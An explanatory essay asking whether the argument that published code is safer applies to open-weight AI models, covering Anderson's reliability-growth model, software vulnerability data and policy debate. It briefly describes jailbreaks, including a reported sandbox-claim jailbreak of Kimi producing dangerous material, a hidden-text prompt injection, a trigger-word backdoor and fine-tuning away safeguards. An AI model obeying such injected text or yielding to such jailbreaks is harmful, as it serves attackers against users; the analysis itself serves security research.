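# Does the open-source security argument apply to open-weight AI models?

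## What are open code and open weights, and what counts as a flaw in each?

Open-source software has published source code that anyone can read, change and share. An open-weight AI model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, run and modify, though its developers usually don't release the training data or training code. Programmers have argued for decades over whether publishing code makes software safer, because more people can look for mistakes, or more dangerous, because attackers can look too. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, analyzed the question mathematically in 2002 and concluded that under ideal assumptions openness helps attackers and defenders equally. The dispute has since extended to AI. Companies including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA wrote in an open letter of July 2026 that open models "allow vulnerabilities to be discovered and remediated",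 according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

In plain words, people who study released code find bugs, and maintainers then fix them. Does the same happen with released weights?

People use the argument to claim both that scrutiny makes a model safer and that access to the model helps people defend other systems. The two claims are easy to confuse, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. If a researcher takes apart Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and finds a way past its refusals, Moonshot might use the finding to build a safer Kimi. If a hospital technician runs Kimi to look for holes in the hospital's own software, the hospital ends up safer but Kimi does not change.

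### Source code, bugs and patches

Programmers write software as source code, which is text in a language such as C or Python that other programmers can read. For many languages, a program called a compiler translates this text into a file of machine instructions, called a binary, which is what most users install. Compiling takes little computing power, and with some care, two people who compile the same source code get identical binaries. A user can therefore check that an installed program came from the published code.

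A bug is code that does something other than what the programmer intended. Suppose a railway wants to sell half-price tickets to everyone under 16, but the programmer types "age <= 16" instead of "age < 16". Sixteen-year-olds now travel at half price, and anyone who reads the code can point to the "=" that causes the error.

A vulnerability is a flaw that somebody can exploit to make a program do what its owner does not allow. In a textbook example, a program reserves space for a 64-character name but copies in whatever arrives without checking its length. A longer name overwrites neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chooses the extra characters well can take over the program. The fix, called a patch, may be a single line that checks the length first. Maintainers release it as an update, which removes the flaw for each user who installs it and leaves the rest of the program working much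 as before.

### What is in a file of weights

A language model has source code too, but that code determines very little of its behaviour. During training, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Further training turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open-weight model released in July 2025, has 235 billion weights, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Publishing the weights means releasing a file of these numbers, along with enough code to run the model.

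Weights are therefore more like a binary than like source code. The training data and training pipeline together correspond to the source, if anything does, and the training run corresponds to compiling. The comparison is imperfect, though. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that current frontier training is not deterministic, so running the same pipeline twice on the same data yields different weights. Few organisations could afford to repeat a run anyway. So even someone who has the data, the pipeline and the weights cannot readily confirm that the weights came from that data and pipeline.

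However, weights are easier to alter than a binary. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts so that it drafts in the firm's house style. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. The term "safeguard" covers anything meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, whether developers train it into the weights or run it alongside the model.

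### Hosted, open-weight and fully open models

Users can reach a hosted model only through its provider's servers, where the provider can monitor, change or withdraw it. A current example is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked first among proprietary models on 3 December 2026. The strongest open-weight model in the same comparison was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released on 4 November, and the strongest American one was Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and training pipeline. Examples from Zingg and colleagues include OLMo from the research institute Ai2, Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, Apertus 1.5 and Lucie-7B.

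Some companies release the weights of some models and keep others hosted. OpenAI keeps its flagship models hosted but released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Alibaba has offered Qwen3-Max only through its servers while releasing the weights of other Qwen models. Licences for open-weight models also differ. Epoch AI lists Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as unrestricted and Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 31B as open for restricted use, though such restrictions only limit people who respect the licence.

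"Fully open" is also an imprecise term. Zingg and colleagues count training data as open if the developer publishes a large share of it, or a list of web addresses precise enough for others to largely rebuild the collection, although pages disappear and licences change. Developers also often generate part of the data with another model, which may itself be closed. "Open-source model" is even less precise, since some people use it for any model with public code, while others require the data to be public too.

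The levels differ in how much an outsider can check. With a hosted model, an outsider can send prompts, study the replies and look for signs that the provider has quietly swapped one model for another. With downloadable weights, they can also trace which internal signals accompany a given answer, or compute which small change to an input would alter the output most. If the data and pipeline are available too, they can search the training text, read the processing code and repeat parts of the training.

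They differ just as much in what the developer can still do after release. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists a dependable base that no provider can change or retire as one benefit of open weights. But the same property means that once the weights are out, the developer can never again watch for misuse, cut off a user or withdraw the model. A frozen copy, meaning a downloaded copy that receives no later fixes, can keep running for as long as someone has the hardware.

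### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and backdoors

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should have refused. For example, a quiz app might instruct its model never to reveal the answers, but a player could get them by asking for a short play in which a quizmaster reads them aloud. Real jailbreaks can be about as simple. CBS News reported that researchers at the security company Mindgard gave Kimi 2.6 text saying it was running in a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing, and the model then produced dangerous material.

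In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user, to make it act against the user's interests. For example, a shopper asks an assistant to compare three kettles. One of the product pages contains white text on a white background telling any AI to rank that kettle first, and the assistant recommends it.

A backdoor is harmful behaviour that someone plants in a model to appear only when a chosen trigger is present. As a mild example, someone could add documents to a translation model's training data so that it translates correctly unless the text contains the words "blue teapot", in which case it produces a limerick. Testers would not notice the backdoor unless they happened to enter text containing those words.

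The attacker differs among these flaws. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. In a prompt injection, the attacker is whoever wrote the web page or email, and the user is the victim. Whoever planted a backdoor may have done so months before anyone ran the model, and could be a stranger who posted poisoned text where developers collect data, someone who redistributed a tampered copy, an employee, or the developer itself. Zingg and colleagues consider a similar list of adversaries, from malicious users to malicious developers, and argue that opening the source can help against all of them in software, but that the same does not hold for language models.

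### Why a model flaw is not a bug

People designed code for human readers, and its text has a clear link to what the program does. A reviewer who finds the half-price ticket rule can see what is wrong, why, and what to type instead. Weights have no such link, because no single number among the billions holds the rule "do not reveal quiz answers" or the exception for plays. The leak comes from the same weights that let the model write plays and answer the quiz questions, so no identifiable line produces the unwanted behaviour.

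Correct behaviour is also harder to define for a model than for code. The railway code was flawed because it broke the railway's rule. A developer can write a rule that a model should refuse dangerous requests, but deciding where a chemistry lesson becomes a dangerous recipe takes judgement, and a language model can receive practically any text as input. Zingg and colleagues add that a model may produce unsafe output even if its developer is honest and its training data contains no backdoor, because it generates new text each time. They conclude that developers have to keep scanning for flaws. There is not yet a simple and robust way to patch them, since light corrections through extra training tend not to hold and full retraining is expensive.

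Backdoors are the closest thing in model weights to ordinary bugs, because someone put them there and a particular set of documents caused them. But a few poisoned documents can be enough to create a backdoor, and the training data is too large for anyone to inspect closely. Deleting the documents afterwards does not change weights already trained on them.

The contrast is partly one of degree. Many software faults come from interactions between parts that each look correct, and many programs never had a clear specification. Tools for examining weights may also improve, and Zingg and colleagues limit their conclusions to current methods. But a software maintainer with a bug report can usually expect to find the cause and remove it, whereas a model developer with a jailbreak report has an example of bad behaviour and must work out how many other inputs would produce the same behaviour.

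### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

Open-weight models are months behind the best hosted ones, and their flaws would matter less if the lag were years. The usual way to measure the lag is to find the first hosted model that reached an open-weight model's score and count the time between them. Raschka did this with an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that puts models of different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old when Kimi's weights came out. Kimi was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days simply because time had passed.

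Epoch AI uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, and its *Open-weight models* gives the dates of its successive estimates. AISI, Barry and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provide separate figures for cyber ability, meaning skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. Barry's figures appear in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, and NIST's estimate appears in The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

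| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Average of the leaders | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the leaders since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| NIST, in The Straits Times | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
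| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

The lag in general ability shows no clear trend. Raschka's figures at release rise from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1, then fall to 95 for Kimi K3, and the extra month in Epoch AI's newer estimate is too small to establish a trend. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, put the general lag higher, at four to eight months based on outside data, after two years of narrowing. All of these figures compare publicly available models, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

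The cyber figures depend heavily on the test. AISI's lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as a Claude model released four months before it. Its upper figure comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that attack as a Claude model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. It also says its set-up probably underestimated the open models slightly.

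Barry's and NIST's estimates for the newer GLM-5.3 differ by about two to three months, presumably because they used different tests. Other results for the same model vary even more. The Straits Times reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos. But the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical set.

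A model can also be close to the frontier in general ability but far behind it in hacking. Kimi K3 was about three months behind the frontier on Raschka's general measure. British and American government testers examined its hacking ability in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives its overall score as 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

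The lag may widen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, could fall to nine months behind as the United States tightens access to chips and American companies make it harder to train rival models on their models' outputs. This is a projection, and Raschka's December figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro does not show it yet. AISI considers the length of the lag important because it gives defenders time to prepare, using the best hosted models, before similar abilities may become available without the same safeguards.

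## Why does the reliability-growth model say openness helps attackers and defenders equally?

The dispute over published code goes back to Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, which holds that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Anderson modeled the dispute mathematically in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002). Access to source code helps an attacker find flaws faster, but it also helps earlier testers find them, so fewer remain when the attacker arrives. Anderson's symmetry result is that these two effects cancel exactly under ideal assumptions.

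### How the failure rate falls with testing

A reliability-growth model is a statistical model of how a system's failure rate falls as testers find flaws and programmers fix them. Engineers built these models for all kinds of failures, but Anderson applied them only to security flaws, so a "failure" here means that someone has found a way to break in.

Each flaw has a failure rate ε (epsilon), the average number of times it would cause a failure per hour of random testing. A flaw with ε = 1/10 causes a failure about once every ten hours. The chance that a flaw goes undetected through t hours of testing is e^(−εt). For ε = 1/10, that chance is 37% after ten hours and under 1% after fifty.

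A large program has many flaws, and most of them turn up rarely. In the model, the number of flaws with failure rates between ε and ε + dε is (k/ε)dε, where k is a constant that is smaller for better code. Every tenfold range of failure rates therefore contains the same number of flaws, about 2.3 times k. For example, as many flaws turn up once every 100 to 1,000 hours as once every 1,000 to 10,000 hours.

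Now suppose testers work for t hours and programmers fix whatever they find. Of the flaws with rates near ε, a fraction e^(−εt) survives, and each survivor causes ε failures per hour. Adding these up over all rates from zero to infinity gives the failure rate of the whole program:

E(t) = ∫ ε (k/ε) e^(−εt) dε = k ∫ e^(−εt) dε = k/t

The ε in front cancels the ε in the density, and the area under the remaining curve is 1/t. (Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, a 2005 book chapter on the same result, leaves out the leading ε in the main text but includes it in the appendix.)

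If k = 1, a program needs 10,000 hours of testing before it runs for an average of 10,000 hours between failures. Safety engineers had already learned this from experience, beginning with a 1980s study of bugs in IBM mainframes. Reliability improves slowly because each doubling takes as much testing as all the testing before it.

Part of the reason for the density k/ε is that a program's expected failure rate after t hours of testing is at most proportional to 1/t. A flaw of rate ε adds εe^(−εt) to the expected failure rate. This is small both for obvious flaws, which testers have almost certainly caught, and for very obscure ones, which hardly ever turn up. It is largest when ε = 1/t, where it is about 0.37/t. A program that started with N flaws is therefore expected to fail at most about 0.37N/t times an hour, whatever the rates of its flaws. Anderson credits Bishop and Bloomfield with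 proving in 1996 that 1/t is the worst-case behaviour. Anderson, Brady and Ball then used methods from statistical mechanics to argue that it is also the expected behaviour, up to a constant factor, and that a well-tested program has the density k/ε.

The argument applies to large systems in the long middle of their life, when the number of tests far exceeds the original number of flaws but is still far below the number of possible inputs. A small program with a handful of similar flaws can follow a quite different reliability curve.

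### What happens when closure makes flaws harder to find

In Anderson's model, open and closed systems differ only in how hard it is to find and fix a flaw. If closing the source makes flaws λ (lambda) times harder to find, a flaw that turned up ε times an hour turns up ε/λ times an hour for anyone without the source. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. With λ = 5, a bug that took ten minutes to find takes 50.

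If everyone has to work without the source, testers leave more flaws behind, since a fraction e^(−εt/λ) now survives. But the attacker also hits each survivor only ε/λ times an hour. The failure rate is

∫ (ε/λ) (k/ε) e^(−εt/λ) dε = (k/λ)(λ/t) = k/t

which is the same as for the open program. The λ cancels.

If the testers had the source but the attackers don't, as few bugs survive testing as in the open program and the attackers find them more slowly, so the failure rate is k/(λt). If the attackers have the source but the testers didn't, more bugs survive and the attackers find them quickly, so the rate is λk/t. The table shows the failure rates for k = 1, λ = 5 and 10,000 hours of testing.

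| Who lacks the source | Failure rate | Average time for an attacker to find a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | k/t | 10,000 hours |
| Past testers and attackers | k/t | 10,000 hours |
| Attackers only | k/(λt) | 50,000 hours |
| Past testers only | λk/t | 2,000 hours |

Anderson thinks the advantage a company gets from testing with the source in-house and selling only the binary soon fades, because outsiders without the source end up doing most of the testing. Suppose 30 employees each test for 1,000 hours with the source, and then 20,000 customers each try a trial version for 1,000 hours without it. Even if λ is 100, the employees' 30,000 hours are worth only 3 million customer hours, compared with the customers' 20 million. The failure rate is just 13% lower than if the employees had done no testing.

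The opposite happens when a program is tested with its source closed and the source then leaks. *Increased security through open source* (Hoepman and Jacobs, 2008) mentions two such leaks. Researchers found serious vulnerabilities in leaked code from Diebold voting machines, and after parts of the Windows NT source became public, someone published an exploit based on them within days. In the example in the table, a leak immediately makes the attacker five times faster, but another 8,000 hours of testing with the source would bring the attacker's average back up to 10,000 hours.

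Hoepman and Jacobs accept that opening a system makes a successful attack more likely at first, but they think openness makes it more secure in the long run. They argue that attackers can analyze a closed binary with debuggers and disassemblers, while its users have to wait for the vendor to repair it. One way to model this is to let closure slow attackers by a factor a and defenders by a factor b. The failure rate is then (b/a)(k/t), so closure does harm if b is larger than a. Their numerical evidence is a finding from earlier work that patches for open-source software came out almost twice as fast. That is relevant, but it measures how quickly developers repaired known flaws, not how quickly anyone found new ones.

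### Too many rare flaws, or too few

The cancellation also depends on the failure rate falling as 1/t. Anderson gives an extreme example in which it does not, where a system has a million bugs and each turns up once in a billion hours. Together they cause a failure every 1,000 hours, so an attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who spends a million hours will find around a thousand bugs, but has only a 0.1% chance of having found the one the attacker will use. Fixing those thousand bugs raises the time the attacker needs from 1,000 hours to 1,001.

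These bugs are too numerous, or replaced too quickly, to form a depletable pool, in which finding and fixing flaws makes the next one measurably harder to find. In this case, closing the system would favour the defender. If it makes everyone work five times more slowly, the attacker needs 5,000 hours instead of 1,000, while the defender loses almost nothing because their testing was achieving almost nothing anyway.

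The reverse is true of a program with a single flaw that turns up on average once in 100 hours of testing with the source. A thousand hours of such testing would almost certainly catch it. If closing the source makes testing five times slower, the flaw has a 14% chance of surviving those thousand hours. An attacker is then about 600 times more likely to find it in the next hour than in the open program, even though closure slows the attacker too. Closure therefore helps defenders when testing removes few of the flaws and hurts them when it removes nearly all. The model's result that openness helps both sides equally applies between these extremes.

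### The six assumptions

Anderson states the first four of these assumptions. The algebra needs the other two as well, but he leaves them implicit.

1. The system has enough flaws for statistics to work.
2. The flaws are independent, so that finding one gives no clue to another, and their failure rates follow a common distribution.
3. Testers and attackers come across flaws at random.
4. Programmers fix each flaw as soon as someone finds it, and the fix adds no new flaw.
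5. The fix reaches the copy that is under attack.
6. Whoever controls that copy wants the fix.

The algebra contains only one program, so the attacker faces the same copy that the testers improved. In practice, every user has a separate copy. Anderson discusses the resulting delays in patching in the 2005 chapter, where he notes that most network attacks used published flaws for which patches already existed. He adds that customers can have good reasons to wait, since an update may break a critical system. But he treats such delays as transient effects, which matter only before the system settles into its long-run behaviour. For a frozen copy of an AI model, the delay is permanent. Hoepman and Jacobs exclude embedded systems, such as the software inside an appliance, from their own argument because owners usually cannot patch them easily.

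The last assumption seems too obvious to state because the person who controls a copy of ordinary software is usually the person an attack would harm. Pay television is an exception. When Sky encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany could no longer watch it legally and worked hard to break the encryption. Anderson uses the story to show how the number of hostile testers can suddenly jump. But a student who had got the channel working again would have had little reason to want Sky to repair the flaw.

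### What Anderson expected to break the symmetry

Anderson compares his theorem to the result in auction theory that, under ideal conditions, every well-behaved auction raises the same revenue. In practice, small differences in the rules led to very different revenues when European governments auctioned radio spectrum to phone companies, and Britain and Denmark raised far more than the Netherlands and Austria. The theorem is still useful because auction designers can use it to identify which conditions to check. Anderson wanted people to read his own result in the same way, and wrote in his conclusion, "I have not proved that open and closed systems are always equivalent".

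Much of the 2005 chapter lists reasons why the symmetry might fail, some of which concern the quality of the code or testing. Programmers who know that strangers will read their work may take more care, while commercial deadlines lead companies to ship products with known bugs. Users of open software may also send in better bug reports. Anderson points out that Windows and GNU/Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users. If their code and testing had been equally good, Windows should have been 10 to 20 times more reliable. He infers that GNU/Linux made up the difference through better code, better testing or both.

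But volunteers mostly fix what irritates them. Few may want to check the device drivers for smartcards, whereas an enemy government can pay people to study them. Anderson also cites the economist Hal Varian's work on defenders whose security depends on the sum of their efforts. Each has a reason to leave the work to the others, so together they do less than would be best for them all.

Vendors may also fail to fix flaws they know about. IBM did not fix mainframe bugs until customers had reported them eight times. Anderson and his colleagues once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame. Anderson says the US government preferred to hear about some flaws first so that its agencies could exploit them for a while. Cost can also be a respectable reason to keep source code closed. If trial users had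 the source, they would find more bugs and the vendor's staff would have to fix them all, but the software's reliability would be the same as before.

Flaws also come in families. Many of the vulnerabilities of the time were stack overflows, which exploit overlong input, as in the example of the 64-character name. An attacker could write one tool to try this on a whole system. Later, defenders developed tools that blocked the whole family. Defenders did worse with the processors that protect PINs in cash machine networks, which had been around for some 20 years but which few outsiders had studied. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the processors became largely ineffective.

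Finally, the program changes over time, and nobody searches it at random. New features bring new flaws, and if they arrive fast enough, they offset all the gains from testing. One tester may quickly find several bugs in a program that seems reliable to another. And when a researcher publishes a new kind of attack, it may be easy to check whether it works on Linux by reading the source, but checking Windows may take much longer. Anderson does not try to add these effects up. Several can help either side, and he says it takes data to find out which matter most.

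### How the model fared on software data

Data can test whether finding flaws makes the next ones harder to find. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla looked for this effect in ICAT, NIST's public index of software vulnerabilities. He selected programs with at least 20 listed vulnerabilities and dated each vulnerability by the release of the earliest version it affected, which left him with 1,391 usable cases.

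Rescorla followed four operating systems from their release, two of them closed (Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1) and two open (FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0). Each had between 39 and 111 vulnerabilities. He fitted straight lines and exponential curves to the number of vulnerabilities discovered per quarter, and no system showed a statistically significant decline. The Windows NT data was so irregular that the exponential fit failed. He also grouped vulnerabilities by the year in which they first appeared in released software, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in discoveries.

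All the data together did show a downward trend, but Rescorla expected this to exaggerate the effect, because recent programs could not yet have any old vulnerabilities. Even so, the curve he fitted implies that it takes about 2.8 years to find half of the vulnerabilities. (His text gives 2.5 years in one place and three and a half in another.)

Rescorla concluded that it might be a mistake to publish vulnerabilities at all. Publication exposes everyone who has not yet installed the fix. Silence does harm only if an attacker later finds the same flaw, with some probability p. Let D be the damage that follows publication, and S the extra damage that attackers do while they alone know about the flaw. Publishing then reduces the expected damage only if

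p(S + D) > D

If S is a quarter of D, for example, p has to be above 80%. But if the stock of flaws is practically endless, the chance that someone finds the same one again is tiny. Rescorla said his data was in bad shape and could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which is weaker than showing that the rate is constant. His argument covered only routine flaws of known types, and he thought research into new types might well be worthwhile.

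In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter suspected that the data was the problem. ICAT could omit older versions of a program that had the same vulnerability, which made vulnerabilities look younger than they were. Ozment and Schechter therefore studied a single system, OpenBSD, whose complete editing history is public, and checked old versions of its code by hand to find when each vulnerability first appeared.

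Their data covers 140 vulnerabilities in 15 versions released over seven and a half years, and 87 of the vulnerabilities were already present in the first version. Reports of these old vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. Ozment and Schechter also tried seven reliability-growth models, and only Musa's logarithmic model fitted the data and predicted it acceptably. According to this model, the rate fell from one report every 20 days to one every 42, and people had found 67.6% of the old vulnerabilities by the end. In Musa's model, as in Anderson's, the failure rate eventually falls as 1/t rather than exponentially.

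So OpenBSD's stock of old flaws was shrinking, but not quickly. It took at least 2.6 years for half of the reported ones to be found. OpenBSD is also a favourable case. Ozment and Schechter chose it because its developers had long put security first. And they sometimes had to count a bundle of fixes as a single vulnerability, which they say may exaggerate the decline.

The two studies' findings conflict less than they appear to. The k/t curve is steep at first but soon becomes very flat, and programs have usually been tested a lot before release. Anderson read Rescorla's results as consistent with the very slow improvement that his own model predicts.

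Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (2022). They collected 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD and 1,630 in the web browser Firefox. The number of vulnerabilities per line of code fell over time in both, but newly written code did not get reliably better, so the improvement came from repairing old code. The median vulnerability lasted 477 days in OpenBSD and 308 days in Firefox, and a tenth of those in OpenBSD lasted more than seven years. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that part of the decline may not be real, because the newest releases probably contain flaws that nobody has found yet.

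A more basic problem with all of these studies is that they measure time by the calendar, whereas t in the model is hours of testing. Under the k/t rule, every doubling of the total testing time uncovers the same number of flaws, about 0.7k. If the total doubles each year, people will find the same number of flaws each year, even though each hour of testing finds fewer. Yearly reports can therefore stay constant while the pool of undiscovered flaws shrinks, or fall only because people have lost interest. Rescorla reports being unable to measure effort, as do Ozment and Schechter. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found one sign that effort matters. In 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, the software family that includes Firefox, the number of people who contributed fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes.

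In their survey *Information Security Economics*, Anderson and Moore say the open-source question may be empirical, with the answer depending on how closely a given system follows the model. They read the evidence after Rescorla as a sign that disclosure can improve security in the long run. They cite the decline that Ozment and Schechter found, as well as a separate result by Ozment that people are likely to rediscover the same vulnerabilities, which would raise Rescorla's p. They also cite Arora and colleagues, who found that vendors released fixes sooner after public disclosure, and that attacks increased at first but reported vulnerabilities declined over time.

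Even a clear decline would support only one part of the symmetry result, that testing depletes the flaws. It would not show that attackers and defenders gain equally from the source code. To test that, Anderson suggested in both papers studying a program that had split into open and closed versions, since both would have started with the same flaws. None of these studies examined such a program. Rescorla included two open and two closed systems, but he found no clear trend in any of them, so they offer little basis for a comparison.

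## Who applies the open-source argument to model weights, and what do they claim?

A dispute in February 2019 brought the vocabulary of software security into AI. OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the weights of its larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a computer security term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. OpenAI's critics also borrowed from computer security. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, published a similar model in full and argued that researchers need such tools to guard against them. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published it to show that an attacker could easily do the same. One of them objected that OpenAI was waiting several months, while security researchers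 often wait only about one month.

### When publication helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, recount this dispute and warn that conclusions from software may not hold for AI. They ask when a publication helps defenders more than attackers. The benefit to attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication therefore helps attackers most when they can apply a result but could not have produced it themselves. With weights, that includes anyone who can run a model but could not pay to train one. The benefit to defenders also depends on how many people will work on a fix, whether a good fix exists, and how hard it is to get the fix to everyone who needs it.

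Software usually does well on these tests. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway. Locks do much worse. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world.

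Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to resemble the locks more often than software does, because many misuses of AI exploit social habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, which exploits people's habit of recognising one another by voice, and nobody can patch that habit. Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected a common excuse for publishing, that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They argued that if every researcher reasons this way, everything gets published, so researchers should ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow.

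They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They base this on reasoning from examples, without any measurements. They leave out benefits unrelated to security and deal mainly with misuse of a working technology rather than defects in it.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, applied the same framework to downloadable weights. They accept that openness has brought large net benefits for most software and most AI so far, but think the risks may outweigh the benefits for some highly capable near-future models. Anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards or train it to have new dangerous abilities. Fixes are slow and imperfect, and products built on a flawed model inherit its flaws. Users also have less reason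 to install a fix, because software updates normally improve a program for its user, while safety updates often remove something the model could do. Someone who uses an image generator for nude art, for example, may prefer the old version.

Seger and colleagues also think that opening a model helps less with discrete bugs than with complex safety problems. This is nearly the reverse of the usual argument for open-source software, which is that a crowd of reviewers is good at catching bugs. And they doubt that scrutiny requires public release. A developer could give the weights privately to auditors whom someone else selects, or pay members of the public who report unsafe behaviour. Fewer people would examine the model than after a public release, and the weights could still leak. Meta at first gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, but the weights leaked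 online a week later.

### The American debate of 2024

In 2024 the US government had to take a position on open weights because an executive order required the Department of Commerce to report on them. That year Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the simplest version of the comparison with software. According to Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama*, he argued that open models should be safer against unintentional harm because many people can examine them, and added, "Historically, open source software has been more secure for this reason." The studies of software flaws that began with Rescorla cannot confirm this because they hardly compare open programs with closed ones. Zuckerberg limited his safety claim to unintentional harm, but later versions of the argument often drop that limit.

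In *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons of Open Source*, Cable and Black, two officials at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), build their analysis on the same limit. They divide harms by whether the deployer, meaning whoever runs the model, wants them. If an electricity company runs a model with a security flaw, it wants the flaw fixed, and Cable and Black think public study can help as it does in software. If a criminal runs a model to attack the electricity company, the criminal will get round many of the protections the developer built in. In Anderson's terms, the assumption that whoever controls a copy wants the fix holds for the company but not for the criminal.

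Cable and Black also draw on the history of free hacking tools, which security testers and criminals have both long used. They report a general consensus among security professionals that publishing these tools does more good than harm, partly because criminals would get them anyway, but they give no data to support it. Even if the consensus is right, it is about whether the tools help defend other systems, not whether publishing a tool makes the tool itself harder to misuse.

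*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a common way to assess marginal risk, which is the harm that open models add to what people could already do with hosted models or older technology such as web search. An analyst first names the threat, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, judges how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six may still be right, but on their own they do not show that open models increase the risk.

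Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two cases and reached opposite conclusions. They found that open models added little risk in the automated search for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the new models too, and no one had shown that criminals were using open models successfully. They found that open models did add risk when used to make altered sexual images of real people without their consent, because people had already made vast numbers of these images and defences looked weak.

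The judgement on vulnerabilities is now out of date. It assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift much as models improved. In 2024 there was little to test these assumptions on. By 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.3 was producing working attacks nearly as often as Anthropic's restricted Mythos in Anthropic's tests. Kapoor and colleagues' method still applies, but someone needs to repeat it with current models.

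On 30 July 2024, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 2024) recommended that the government monitor open models without imposing restrictions. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* lists the three courses it considered: restricting weights, building the capacity to monitor and respond to risks, and accepting or promoting openness. In passages quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), the agency admitted that it could offer "relatively little insight" into future models and that quantifying the marginal risks and benefits was extremely difficult. It therefore wanted better evidence first. Advocates are right to cite the recommendation as official support for openness, but these passages do not show that public scrutiny makes models safer.

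### The letter of July 2026 and Anthropic's reply

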